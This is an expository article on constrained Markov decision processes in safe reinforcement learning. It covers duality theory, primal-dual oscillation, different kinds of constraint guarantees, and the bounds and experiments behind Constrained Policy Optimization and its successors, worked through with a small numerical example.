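# Constrained Markov decision processes in safe reinforcement learning and language-model training

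## Constrained Markov decision processes and what the theory guarantees

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can while keeping the expected total of a separate quantity, the cost, under a fixed limit. The model grew out of operations research, and the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) lists applications in electric grids, networking, robotics and finance. For example, a network controller may try to carry as much traffic as possible while keeping average connectivity above a target.

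Since about 2017, researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error instead of from a known model, have used CMDPs to make learned behaviour safer, at first mostly with simulated robots and later with language models. CMDPs are appealing partly because they measure and limit harm separately, where an ordinary reward would combine it with everything else, and partly because researchers have proved theorems about them. How much of the theory applies to a large trained system depends on exactly what the theorems guarantee, and a very small example can show most of this.

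### Rewards, costs and limits

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $P(s'|s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a distribution $\rho$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent acts by a policy $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes distant rewards count less: a reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$. The score of a policy is

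$$J_r(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ turns the discounted total into an average per decision, so a policy that earns 5 at every step scores 5. Many papers leave it out, which changes only the units.

A CMDP adds cost signals $c_1,\dots,c_m$, scored in the same way, and a limit $d_i$ for each:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m.$$

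A policy that meets every limit is feasible. Some authors write the constraints as extra rewards that must stay above a threshold, which is the same problem with the signs flipped. Because $J_c$ is an expectation over starting states, chance in the environment and the policy's own random choices, a feasible policy may go well over the limit on a particular occasion.

The example has one state and two actions. "Fast" gives reward 10 and cost 1, and "slow" gives reward 4 and cost 0. The limit on average cost is 0.25 per decision. If the agent plays fast with probability $p$, its average reward is $4+6p$ and its average cost is $p$. The best feasible choice is therefore $p=0.25$, for an average reward of 5.5. Always playing slow earns 4, and always playing fast earns 10 at four times the permitted cost.

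### Solving a small problem exactly

With few states and actions, and known transition probabilities, a CMDP becomes a linear program: a linear expression to maximize under linear constraints, which standard software solves. The trick is to search over how often the agent uses each action in each state, instead of searching over policies. For a policy $\pi$, let

$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

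be the discounted share of decisions in which the agent is in $s$ and takes $a$. These shares, which the literature calls state-action frequencies or occupancy measures, add up to 1. Reward and cost are both linear in them: $J_r=\sum x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and likewise for each cost. Neither is linear in the policy itself, since a different action now changes which states the agent meets later.

Not every table of numbers is a possible set of frequencies. The share of time in a state has to match the share of arrivals there:

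$$\sum_a x(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\rho(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,x(s,a).$$

One such equation per state, together with $x\ge 0$, describes exactly the frequencies that policies can produce, including policies with memory. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 blog post, shows that for any policy that uses the whole history, some policy that uses only the current state has the same frequencies, so reaching the optimum doesn't require the history. The solver maximizes $\sum x\,r$ subject to the flow equations and the cost limits, and the policy is then $\pi(a|s)=x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$. In the one-state example, the flow equation becomes $x_{\text{fast}}+x_{\text{slow}}=1$, the cost limit becomes $x_{\text{fast}}\le 0.25$, and the solver returns $x_{\text{fast}}=0.25$ and $x_{\text{slow}}=0.75$.

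So the optimal policy tosses a biased coin. An ordinary MDP never requires this, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. Under a cost limit, every feasible deterministic policy may be worse, as here, where the only one earns 4. However, *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. For finite problems, this follows from a linear program with one constraint per state plus the $M$ cost limits. A corner solution has at most as many positive variables as constraints, and every visited state uses at least one, which leaves at most $M$ for extra actions. A CMDP with a thousand states and one cost limit therefore needs to randomize in at most one state.

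Engineers may still object to randomized policies. The blog post mentions websites and self-driving cars, where random decisions raise questions of accountability. But banning randomness makes the problem harder to solve. Even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The proof turns a road map into a CMDP in which towns are states, roads are actions, and the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it leaves home. A deterministic policy that comes home every $m$ steps has total discounted reward $1/(1-\gamma^m)$. Two constraints can force this total to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, where $N$ is the number of towns, so a feasible deterministic policy must make a round trip through every town exactly once. Finding out whether such a trip exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

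### A price on cost

The linear program needs the transition probabilities and one variable for every pair of state and action. A robot or a language model offers neither. The alternative is to put a price $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, on cost and to fold it into the objective. With one cost, the combined objective, or Lagrangian, is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr).$$

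For a fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$, so any reinforcement-learning algorithm applies. In the example, $L = 4+0.25\lambda+(6-\lambda)p$.

Let $D(\lambda)$ be the largest value of $L$ over all policies. It is never below the constrained optimum, because a feasible policy has $J_c-d\le 0$ and so the penalty term cannot lower its score. Every multiplier therefore gives an upper bound on the achievable reward, and the dual problem is to find the multiplier with the lowest bound. In the example, always-fast is the best response when $\lambda$ is below 6, which gives $D(\lambda)=10-0.75\lambda$. Above 6, always-slow is the best response and $D(\lambda)=4+0.25\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda=6$, where $D=5.5$, the constrained optimum. This multiplier is also the rate at which the optimal reward rises as the limit is loosened, so loosening the limit by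 0.01 would earn 0.06 more reward.

That the lowest bound touches the optimum is called strong duality, or a zero duality gap, and for a problem that is not convex in the policy it is far from automatic. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already studied the question for countable state spaces and found no gap under suitable conditions. Paternain and colleagues proved the result for continuous states and actions, provided that rewards are bounded and that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition. Their argument goes back to the frequencies. Take the best policy for a strict limit and the best policy for a loose one. The achievable frequencies form a convex set, so some policy has frequencies exactly halfway between the two, and with them the halfway reward and the halfway cost. The best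 policy for the halfway limit does at least as well. Hence the optimal reward, as a function of the limit, is concave, and together with Slater's condition a theorem of convex analysis then closes the gap. (For neural-network policies they showed that a small gap remains, which shrinks as the network approximates arbitrary policies more closely.)

Slater's condition also keeps the multiplier finite. Suppose a policy $\hat\pi$ stays under the limit by a margin $\varphi$. Then $L(\hat\pi,\lambda^*)$ is at least $J_r(\hat\pi)+\lambda^*\varphi$, and it cannot exceed $D(\lambda^*)$, which equals the optimal reward $J_r^*$. So

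$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J_r^*-J_r(\hat\pi)}{\varphi}.$$

With always-slow as $\hat\pi$, the bound is $(5.5-4)/0.25=6$, which is exact. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it simplifies to one over the margin, the form used in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024). Writers tend to call the condition mild. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) justifies it on the grounds that designers usually know some policy with slack. But if slow had a cost of 0.3 in the example, no policy could meet the limit of 0.25, and any procedure that raises the multiplier until the limit holds would raise it forever.

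### Adjusting the price during training

Nobody knows the 6 in advance. A Lagrangian, or primal-dual, method finds it by alternation. It improves the policy against the current price, measures the cost, and then moves the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\bigl\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\bigr\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when cost exceeds the limit and falls when cost is below it, though never below zero. The step size $\eta$ controls how much it changes. With a fixed penalty, the designer chooses $\lambda$ once and does not change it.

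Take $\eta=0.4$, start the example at $\lambda=0.25$, and let the agent find the best policy at each price. Always-fast overshoots the limit by 0.75, so each such policy adds 0.3 to the multiplier. Always-slow undershoots by 0.25 and takes off 0.1. For the first twenty rounds the best policy is always-fast. Then this happens:

| Round | Multiplier | Best policy | Cost | Reward | Next multiplier |
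|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.95 | always fast | 1 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 21 | 6.25 | always slow | 0 | 4 | 6.15 |
| 22 | 6.15 | always slow | 0 | 4 | 6.05 |
| 23 | 6.05 | always slow | 0 | 4 | 5.95 |
| 24 | 5.95 | always fast | 1 | 10 | 6.25 |

The cycle repeats indefinitely. From the twentieth round on, the average cost over any four consecutive rounds is 0.25 and the average reward is 5.5. These averages equal the optimum, but no policy in the table is optimal.

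The slack keeps the multiplier bounded, which forces the average overshoot towards zero. Each round adds at least $\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)$ to the multiplier, so the sum of all overshoots so far is at most the multiplier's total rise divided by $\eta$. In the example, this bound is never more than $(6.25-0.25)/0.4=15$, so after 1,500 rounds the average overshoot is at most 0.01. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) interpret the multiplier as a running record of how far the agent has fallen short. They also proved that the long-run average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds the distance between a single step's signal and its limit. In the example, $\eta B^2/2$ is about 0.11.

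Fixing the multiplier at its optimal value doesn't stop the jumping. At $\lambda=6$ the Lagrangian equals 5.5 whatever $p$ is, so every policy is a best response, including always-fast. The optimal multiplier therefore gives the right value but doesn't identify the right policy. The 2020 blog post calls the hope that a fixed multiplier is enough the scalarization fallacy. Fixing the multiplier turns the CMDP into an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic solution, while the CMDP itself may not have one.

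This can also happen with more than one state. In an example from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place between them. The optimal policy flips a fair coin at every step. If the Lagrange multipliers are unequal, or equal and above 1, the best response neglects at least one of the two regions. If they are equal and below 1, the robot has no reason to linger in either region. If both equal 1, every policy scores the same.

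### The average policy and the last one

The classical proofs cover the mixture, which keeps every policy from training, draws one at random, and follows it. Its expected cost, averaged over the draw, meets the limit up to a small error. In the cycle above, the draw gives the always-slow policy three times in four and the always-fast policy, whose cost is four times the limit, one time in four. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that the mixture takes a lot of memory to store and that a guarantee over the draw offers little assurance in safety-critical uses, since any single policy may exceed the limit by a wide margin.

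*A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that, in a small problem, one can average the state-action frequencies of all the policies and derive a single policy from the average. For the table above, this policy correctly chooses fast a quarter of the time. The method does not carry over to neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. Practitioners instead deploy the last iterate, the policy with which training ends. Stopping the example after round 20 or round 24 would mean deploying always-fast.

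Experiments show the same thing. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), a standard primal-dual method oscillated and its final policy violated the constraint. A variant that adjusted the multiplier with a controller like those used in industrial process control avoided the oscillation but ended far from the best reward. The paper's two new methods came close to the optimum with little or no oscillation. Gradual learning can make temporary violations larger. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a primal-dual method on the monitoring robot, the multiplier crossed the critical value around rollout 382,000, but the policy switched only around rollout 390,000 because the network had to relearn its behaviour. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, and the violations grew larger than with an exact best response.

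There are several repairs, and the most developed one smooths the jump. Add to the objective a small bonus, with weight $\tau$, for the randomness (entropy) of the policy. In the one-state example the best response then becomes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-6)/\tau}},$$

a slope instead of a cliff. With $\tau=0.5$ the value $p=0.25$ corresponds to $\lambda=6+0.5\ln 3\approx 6.55$, and the same update with the same step size now climbs to that price and stays there. Lu and colleagues proved that a method of this kind converges in its last iterate, with several constraints and without the usual assumption that every state can be a starting state. To bring both the reward shortfall and the violation below $\epsilon$, their simplest loop, with one policy update per price change, needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^5$ policy updates, logarithmic factors aside. Each extra decimal place of accuracy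 then costs about 100,000 times more work. If the loop starts from a policy that is already very close to the best response to the first price, the order falls to $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$. A version that solves the whole inner problem between price changes needs $1/\epsilon^2$. The proofs cover finite tables of states and actions and a simple class of policies built on linear features. Deep networks are outside them.

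Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the jumping and use it. They train one policy that takes the multiplier as an additional input, and they keep updating the multiplier after deployment, so the agent switches between behaviours as its accumulated shortfalls rise and fall. This requires the deployed system to keep measuring its own costs. The 2020 blog post instead proposes changing the multiplier quickly and the policy slowly, and notes that nearly all the learning papers do the reverse. In its one-state simulation, only the slowly changing quantity settled. Its author also says he had not seen a complete proof that the scheme works.

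### Four guarantees that sound alike

"The agent satisfies its constraints" can mean at least four different things, and the classical theorems deliver the weakest.

The average guarantee is that expected cost meets the limit, either for one optimal policy or for the mixture of all policies from training. The linear program gives this guarantee exactly, while primal-dual methods give it up to an error that shrinks with more rounds. Last-iterate results are stronger because they apply to the final policy, which is the one deployed.

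A training-time guarantee covers every policy that the agent tries while learning, which is the aim of safe exploration. The multiplier update does not provide one. In the example, the first twenty policies all run at four times the limit, because the multiplier rises only when the agent exceeds the limit. The entropy bonus does not fix this. If the multiplier starts low, the agent approaches $p=0.25$ from above and violates the limit until it gets there. Starting with a high multiplier is more prudent because the agent begins with always-slow, but it still ends up in the cycle. A guarantee for the learning period requires checking each policy change before the agent acts on it.

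An almost-sure constraint is stricter because its limit must hold in every outcome with non-zero probability. Suppose the optimal agent makes 100 decisions and is allowed 25 fast ones. It exceeds that allowance by chance in about 45 runs out of 100, even though it satisfies the CMDP's constraint. A policy that counts decisions and plays fast on every fourth one earns the same average reward of 5.5 and never exceeds the allowance. If the limit of 0.25 applied to each decision separately, only the always-slow policy would satisfy it, with a reward of 4. The reward lost to an almost-sure constraint therefore depends on the period over which it applies. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* treats the case where a discounted loss must almost surely stay under a bound, and recasts it as an ordinary MDP. One natural way to do this is to include the remaining allowance in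 the state.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues guarantee with probability one that the running average of a single, infinitely long trajectory eventually meets the requirements. In their test with four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. At any given moment, though, the agent may be far behind on one of the requirements.

Expected and almost-sure limits also differ in whether an optimal plan stays optimal over time. In an ordinary MDP, an optimal plan remains optimal from every state the agent reaches, which is Bellman's principle. According to *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), a limit on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates this principle in processes that may settle into separate groups of states, while limits on the actual path do not have this problem. Intuitively, an expected limit lets the agent exceed the limit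 in one possible future if it stays far enough below it in another. Once the agent is in the first future, the margin in the second does not help anyone harmed there.

Finally, a confidence guarantee uses a finite amount of data to establish that the limit holds with, say, 95 percent probability. The arithmetic so far took $J_c$ as known, but a real system estimates it from samples. Suppose that costs lie between 0 and 1 and a tester measures an average of 0.20 for some policy. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average, about 600 independent decisions are enough to state with 95 percent confidence that the true average is no higher than 0.25. If the measured average is 0.25, no amount of data is enough to establish this with the same bound, so a designer who wants the guarantee has to aim below the limit. The analysis in the 2024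 paper on offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed stock of recorded decisions, also tightens the threshold by a small margin to allow for errors.

Having one of these guarantees does not mean having the others. A 95 percent assurance about an average does not bound single outcomes, and a final policy that violates no constraints may have violated them many times during training.

### What all four take for granted

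Each guarantee applies to the cost signal, so it covers harm only as far as the signal tracks harm. Suppose fast really does damage 2 but the signal records 1. The method settles on fast a quarter of the time, where the measured cost equals the limit of 0.25 and the multiplier stays constant. The theorems above still hold, but the real damage is 0.5, twice the limit. In a simulator, the designer can often define the cost directly, for example by counting collisions. With language models, the cost signal is itself a model learned from people's judgements, so its errors carry over into the constraint.

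The other shared assumption is that the distribution of situations stays the same. The blog post gives a two-state example with a single decision. An agent that starts on the left can stay, with no reward or safety debit, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a safety debit of 1. An agent that starts on the right gets a reward of 1 and a safety credit of 1. The safety balance must be at least zero on average. If three quarters of starts are on the left, an agent on the left stays with probability 2/3 under the best policy, and the average balance is exactly zero. If nine in ten starts are on the left and the policy is unchanged, the average balance drops to $-0.2$, which violates the limit even though the harm in each state is the same.

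Designers could instead require a policy to meet the limit across a range of possible environments. This problem is harder, and the strong duality that multiplier methods rely on can fail. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval. The duality gap is zero when the interval is a single point but can be positive when it is wider. When the gap is positive, even the best multiplier does not recover the optimal value, let alone the optimal policy.

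## Constrained Policy Optimization and its bound on each training step

The multiplier update corrects a violation only after it has happened, which is too late for a robot arm learning in a factory with people around it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, a method for neural networks that checks each policy change in advance. The paper presented CPO as the first general-purpose algorithm of its kind to stay near its limits in every round of training, and proved a theorem to that effect. With the settings of the paper's own experiments, however, the theorem's bound on the overshoot is far larger than any cost the agent could incur.

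### Judging a new policy from old data

To check a policy change before making it, the learner must estimate the new policy's expected cost using only data from the current policy. This problem, called off-policy evaluation, is hard because the new policy takes different actions and also reaches different states.

CPO starts from the advantage function. For the cost, $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the extra total cost to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ all along. Totals here are discounted totals. Achiam and colleagues leave out the factor $(1-\gamma)$, so costs between 0 and 1 can add up to as much as $1/(1-\gamma)$. A known identity gives the exact difference in cost between a new policy $\pi'$ and the current policy $\pi$:

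$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr].$$

Here $d^{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in state $s$. The learner can estimate almost everything else on the right side from old data. It can compute how likely each policy is to take each recorded action, so it can reweight the records to represent the new policy's choices. It has no data from which to estimate $d^{\pi'}$ directly, because the new policy has not been run yet. CPO uses the old policy's shares $d^{\pi}$ instead, and the result is called a surrogate.

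The surrogate can underestimate a new policy's cost. Suppose a robot in a corridor enters a side room with probability 0.1, and once inside bumps into a machine with probability 0.1, at a cost of 1. The expected cost per run is 0.01. The learner considers raising both probabilities to 0.2. Based on the old policy's data, entering more often adds $0.1\times0.1=0.01$ and bumping more often adds another 0.01, so the surrogate is 0.03. The true cost of the new policy is $0.2\times0.2=0.04$. The surrogate leaves out the extra bumps on the extra visits, because the old policy never made those visits. If the limit were 0.03, the learner would accept a policy that exceeds it by a third.

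The error shrinks faster than the change does. If both probabilities rise only to 0.15, the surrogate is 0.02 and the true cost is 0.0225, so halving the change cuts the error to a quarter. This is the reason for taking small steps, and the paper's theorem bounds the error in terms of the size of the change.

### Bounding the error

For any two policies, Achiam and colleagues proved that

$$J_C(\pi')\le J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr]+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\bigl[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\bigr].$$

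The first two terms on the right are the surrogate, and the last is an upper limit on its error. $D_{TV}$ is the total variation divergence, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in a state. In the corridor example it is 0.1 in both places. The advantage term $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected total cost, over all states, from letting the new policy make a single decision.

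In the proof, replacing one set of state shares with another causes an error of at most $\epsilon_C$ times the total difference between the shares. That difference is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average divergence between the policies, because one changed action can alter every later state, and roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ later decisions count. The identity adds up cost over the same horizon, which contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the denominator contains $(1-\gamma)^2$.

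Earlier bounds of this type used the largest divergence in any state, while the new bound uses the average, which a learner can estimate from samples. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a widely used method without cost limits, already kept an average divergence small at each step, so the theorem also explained part of why TRPO worked. TRPO uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and by Pinsker's inequality the average $D_{TV}$ is at most $\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}/2}$.

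### The guaranteed update and the one CPO uses

One way to use the bound is to require that the surrogate plus its worst possible error stays under the limit $d$:

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr]+\beta_k\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)}\le d,\qquad \beta_k=\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Any policy whose upper bound on expected cost is within the limit is feasible. If the first policy is feasible, this update always has a solution, since the learner can keep its current policy. Every policy during training is then feasible. If the objective includes a penalty like the one in the bound, the reward never falls either.

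Achiam and colleagues did not use it, because the steps would be too small. Suppose the discount is 0.995, as in their experiments, the advantage term is 1, and the current policy is 5 below its limit. Even for a change that leaves the surrogate cost where it was, the KL divergence could be at most about $8\times10^{-9}$. The step size in their experiments was 0.01, more than a million times larger. (The advantage term shrinks as the two policies come closer together, so the real restriction is looser than this. But the term is also a maximum over all states, which no finite sample reveals.)

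CPO therefore drops the error term and puts a hard cap on the size of the step:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The policies within KL divergence $\delta$ of the current one form the trust region. In the one-state example with fast and slow actions, the surrogate is exact because the agent can't end up in a different state. If the agent starts by playing fast with probability 0.05 and $\delta = 0.01$, successive updates raise the probability to about 0.08, 0.13, 0.17 and 0.23, and the fifth stops at the optimum, 0.25. The cost never exceeds the limit, and the policy doesn't cycle between always-fast and always-slow as it did under the multiplier update.

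### How much overshoot the bound permits

With more than one state the surrogate can be wrong, and Proposition 2 of the paper bounds the damage. If $\pi_{k+1}$ solves the trust-region problem exactly, then

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof just adds the worst-case error to the constraint. Each update starts from the true cost of the current policy, so overshoots don't accumulate, and the cost exceeds the limit by at most that error after any number of updates.

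For example, with a step size of 0.01, a discount of 0.99 and an advantage term of 1, the bound allows the cost to exceed its limit by $0.1414\times0.99/0.0001$, or about 1,400. If the cost at each time step is between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound, though true, is uninformative at these values.

The experiments used a discount of 0.995, which makes the bound even looser. With the same step size and advantage term, the bound permits an overshoot of about 5,600, although the largest possible total cost is 200. The cost limits in the experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10. In the task with the limit of 0.1, each bomb the agent picks up adds a cost of 1 and there are eight bombs, so the total cannot exceed 8.

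An advantage term of 1 is reasonable, since it means that in some state, one decision by the new policy raises the expected total cost by the equivalent of one unsafe step. The advantage term would have to be under 0.036 in every state to bring the permitted overshoot below 200, and under 0.002 to keep it to at most 10. Reducing the step size $\delta$ lowers the overshoot only slowly, because the bound depends on the square root of $\delta$. With the advantage term held at 1, an overshoot of 1 would need a step size of about $3\times10^{-10}$.

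The bound covers the worst case, so CPO's actual overshoot may be small, as it was in the corridor example. But if CPO does keep to its limits in practice, Proposition 2 doesn't explain why. It shows that smaller steps reduce the worst-case overshoot, but it gives no usable limit on the size of that overshoot.

### What the running algorithm adds

Proposition 2 also assumes that the learner solves the trust-region problem exactly, using the true value of every expectation in it. The program that Achiam and colleagues ran differs from this exact procedure in six ways.

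- It replaces the objective and the cost constraint by linear approximations around the current network weights, and the KL limit by a quadratic one. The result is a convex problem with one multiplier for each constraint, and with a single cost limit a formula solves it.
- It estimates the current cost, the gradients and the advantages from batches of 50,000 or 100,000 samples, with help from learned value networks. These estimates could be bad enough to matter. With one setting of the estimator, the program greatly overestimated the gradient of the cost for the more complex robots and took unsafe steps, so the researchers searched for a better setting.
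- The formula needs the inverse of a matrix with a row for every network weight. The program approximates the products it needs with the conjugate gradient method, which is iterative and never builds the inverse.
- A line search shortens the proposed step until the sampled estimates of cost and KL divergence meet their limits.
- Sometimes the current policy is so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region can repair it. The program then ignores reward for a round and takes the step that lowers cost fastest.
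- It tightens the cost. A small network predicts the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed horizon (5 or 20 steps), and the program adds this probability to the cost, so the agent starts paying before anything has gone wrong.

Achiam and colleagues recommend tightening the cost as a safety margin because of the approximations in the other five. The recovery step is needed because the program can produce infeasible policies, which the guaranteed update could not.

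CPO computes its Lagrange multiplier from scratch at every update, while a primal-dual method adjusts the one from the previous round, so its multiplier can lag behind the policy. This is the main practical difference between them, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

### Circle and Gather

Achiam and colleagues ran experiments with simulated robots on two tasks, Circle and Gather. They trained a point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks and a simple humanoid on Circle. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running along a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow strip through the middle. The circle had a radius of 10 or 15, and the strip extended 2.5 or 3 to either side of the centre. There are no walls, so only the cost keeps the agent inside the strip. In Gather, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each apple and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The policy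 networks had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, which is small by later standards.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares CPO with TRPO, which ignores the cost, and with a primal-dual method. The primal-dual method takes the same kind of trust-region steps as CPO, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of how each method sets the multiplier. TRPO exceeded the limits, which confirms that maximizing reward alone does not satisfy them. CPO came close to its limit in all five combinations of agent and task, and with the point mass it tracked the limit almost exactly.

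The primal-dual method usually ended with a feasible policy but violated the limit during training. In Ant-Circle, it appeared to stay within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost jumped faster than the multiplier could rise. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point mass safe, though in some cases with a substantial loss of reward. Achiam and colleagues argue that this would not have prevented the Ant-Circle spike, because a high multiplier may already have come down by the time the ant learns to run.

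These curves mostly show the tightened cost, since that is what the algorithm controlled. A separate experiment compared the true cost of CPO with and without the tightening. With it, the policies kept to the true limit better, and the margin nearly cancelled the approximation errors. Without it, CPO still came close to meeting the limit. So most of the compliance came from measuring the cost again each round, taking a limited step and recomputing the multiplier.

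Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with TRPO trained on reward minus a fixed penalty on the tightened cost, using weights of 1, 5 and 50. In Ant-Circle, a weight of 1 produced policies that collected a lot of reward but incurred very high cost, while a weight of 5 produced policies that avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. The optimal policy in the one-state example also switches abruptly, from always-fast to always-slow, at a weight of 6. The causes may differ, though. An ant penalized heavily for every early stumble out of the strip may never discover running, which is a failure of learning and not a property of the optimum.

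A weight other than the three tested, perhaps between 1 and 5, might have done well. But searching for it would require a full training run for each trial, and the unsuccessful trials would include runs like the one with weight 1. CPO needed only the limit, which a designer can state in advance.

CPO's inventors ran all these comparisons on tasks they built for the method. On the later Safety Gym benchmark, CPO did worse than simple Lagrangian methods at staying within the constraint limits.

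### Projection-based CPO

When a policy is over its cost limit, CPO may have to stop improving reward until the policy has recovered, a weakness already visible in 2017. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits the update in two to avoid this. Its method, PCPO, first takes an ordinary TRPO step that ignores the cost, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the surrogate constraint. In the one-state example, an agent that plays fast with probability 0.23 would jump to about 0.29 and then move back to 0.25 in a single update. The agent never acts on the intermediate policy.

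The paper measures "nearest" in two ways, by the KL divergence between the policies and by the Euclidean distance between the network weights. Its theorems concern the KL version. If the policy starts within the limit, the bound on the overshoot is the same as CPO's. If it starts over the limit by an amount $b$, Yang and colleagues proved a new bound, in which $\delta$ becomes $\delta+b^2\alpha$. The extra term is roughly the KL divergence needed to bring the policy back within the limit, so the guarantee weakens as $b$ grows.

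Both proofs assume the set of policies that meet the constraint is closed and convex. That holds for a table of action probabilities, because the surrogate cost is linear in them, but not in general for the policies a neural network can represent. The proofs also use approximations that are accurate only for small steps, and the implementation linearizes the constraint, as CPO does. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the real constraint set may not be convex, but argue that the linear approximation is good enough locally if the step is small enough.

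Their experiments set the step size to 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than in 2017. The permitted overshoot is proportional to the square root of the step size, so it falls only by a factor of ten, to about 560 for an advantage term of 1, while the largest possible total cost is 200. Two traffic-control tasks used a discount of 0.999 and a cost limit of 0. Their permitted overshoot is about 14,000, although the total cannot exceed 1,000 when costs are at most 1 per step.

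PCPO's measured results were much better than that. The experiments covered Circle and Gather with the point mass and the ant, a road grid where the agent controls traffic lights, and a bottleneck where it controls a fleet of autonomous cars. On average, PCPO had 3.5 times less constraint violation than the best existing methods and about 15 percent more reward. At equal reward, it had 66 times less violation than CPO in Point-Circle and 15 times less in Point-Gather. Yang and colleagues report that none of the other algorithms they tested, including CPO, learned feasible policies in all the tasks.

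This result is awkward for the 2017 paper, in which CPO did well on some of the same tasks, but the set-ups differ. Yang and colleagues left out the tightened cost and used the much smaller step size for every method, so they compared the bare updates fairly but did not run CPO as its designers had. Each condition had five runs. Even PCPO violated the limits slightly more often in the traffic tasks, which Yang and colleagues attribute partly to non-convex constraint sets, whereas their theorems assume convex ones.

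Projecting by distance between weights kept costs lower, while the KL projection, which the theorems cover, gave steadier reward.

### Limiting the chance of a bad run

Both methods limit only the expected cost of a run. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) introduces Canary, a method that keeps the trust region but requires the probability that a run's total cost $C$ exceeds a limit $\ell$ to be at most $\varepsilon$. In most cases of interest, this is stricter than a limit on the expected cost. It is weaker than an almost-sure constraint, which would need $\varepsilon=0$.

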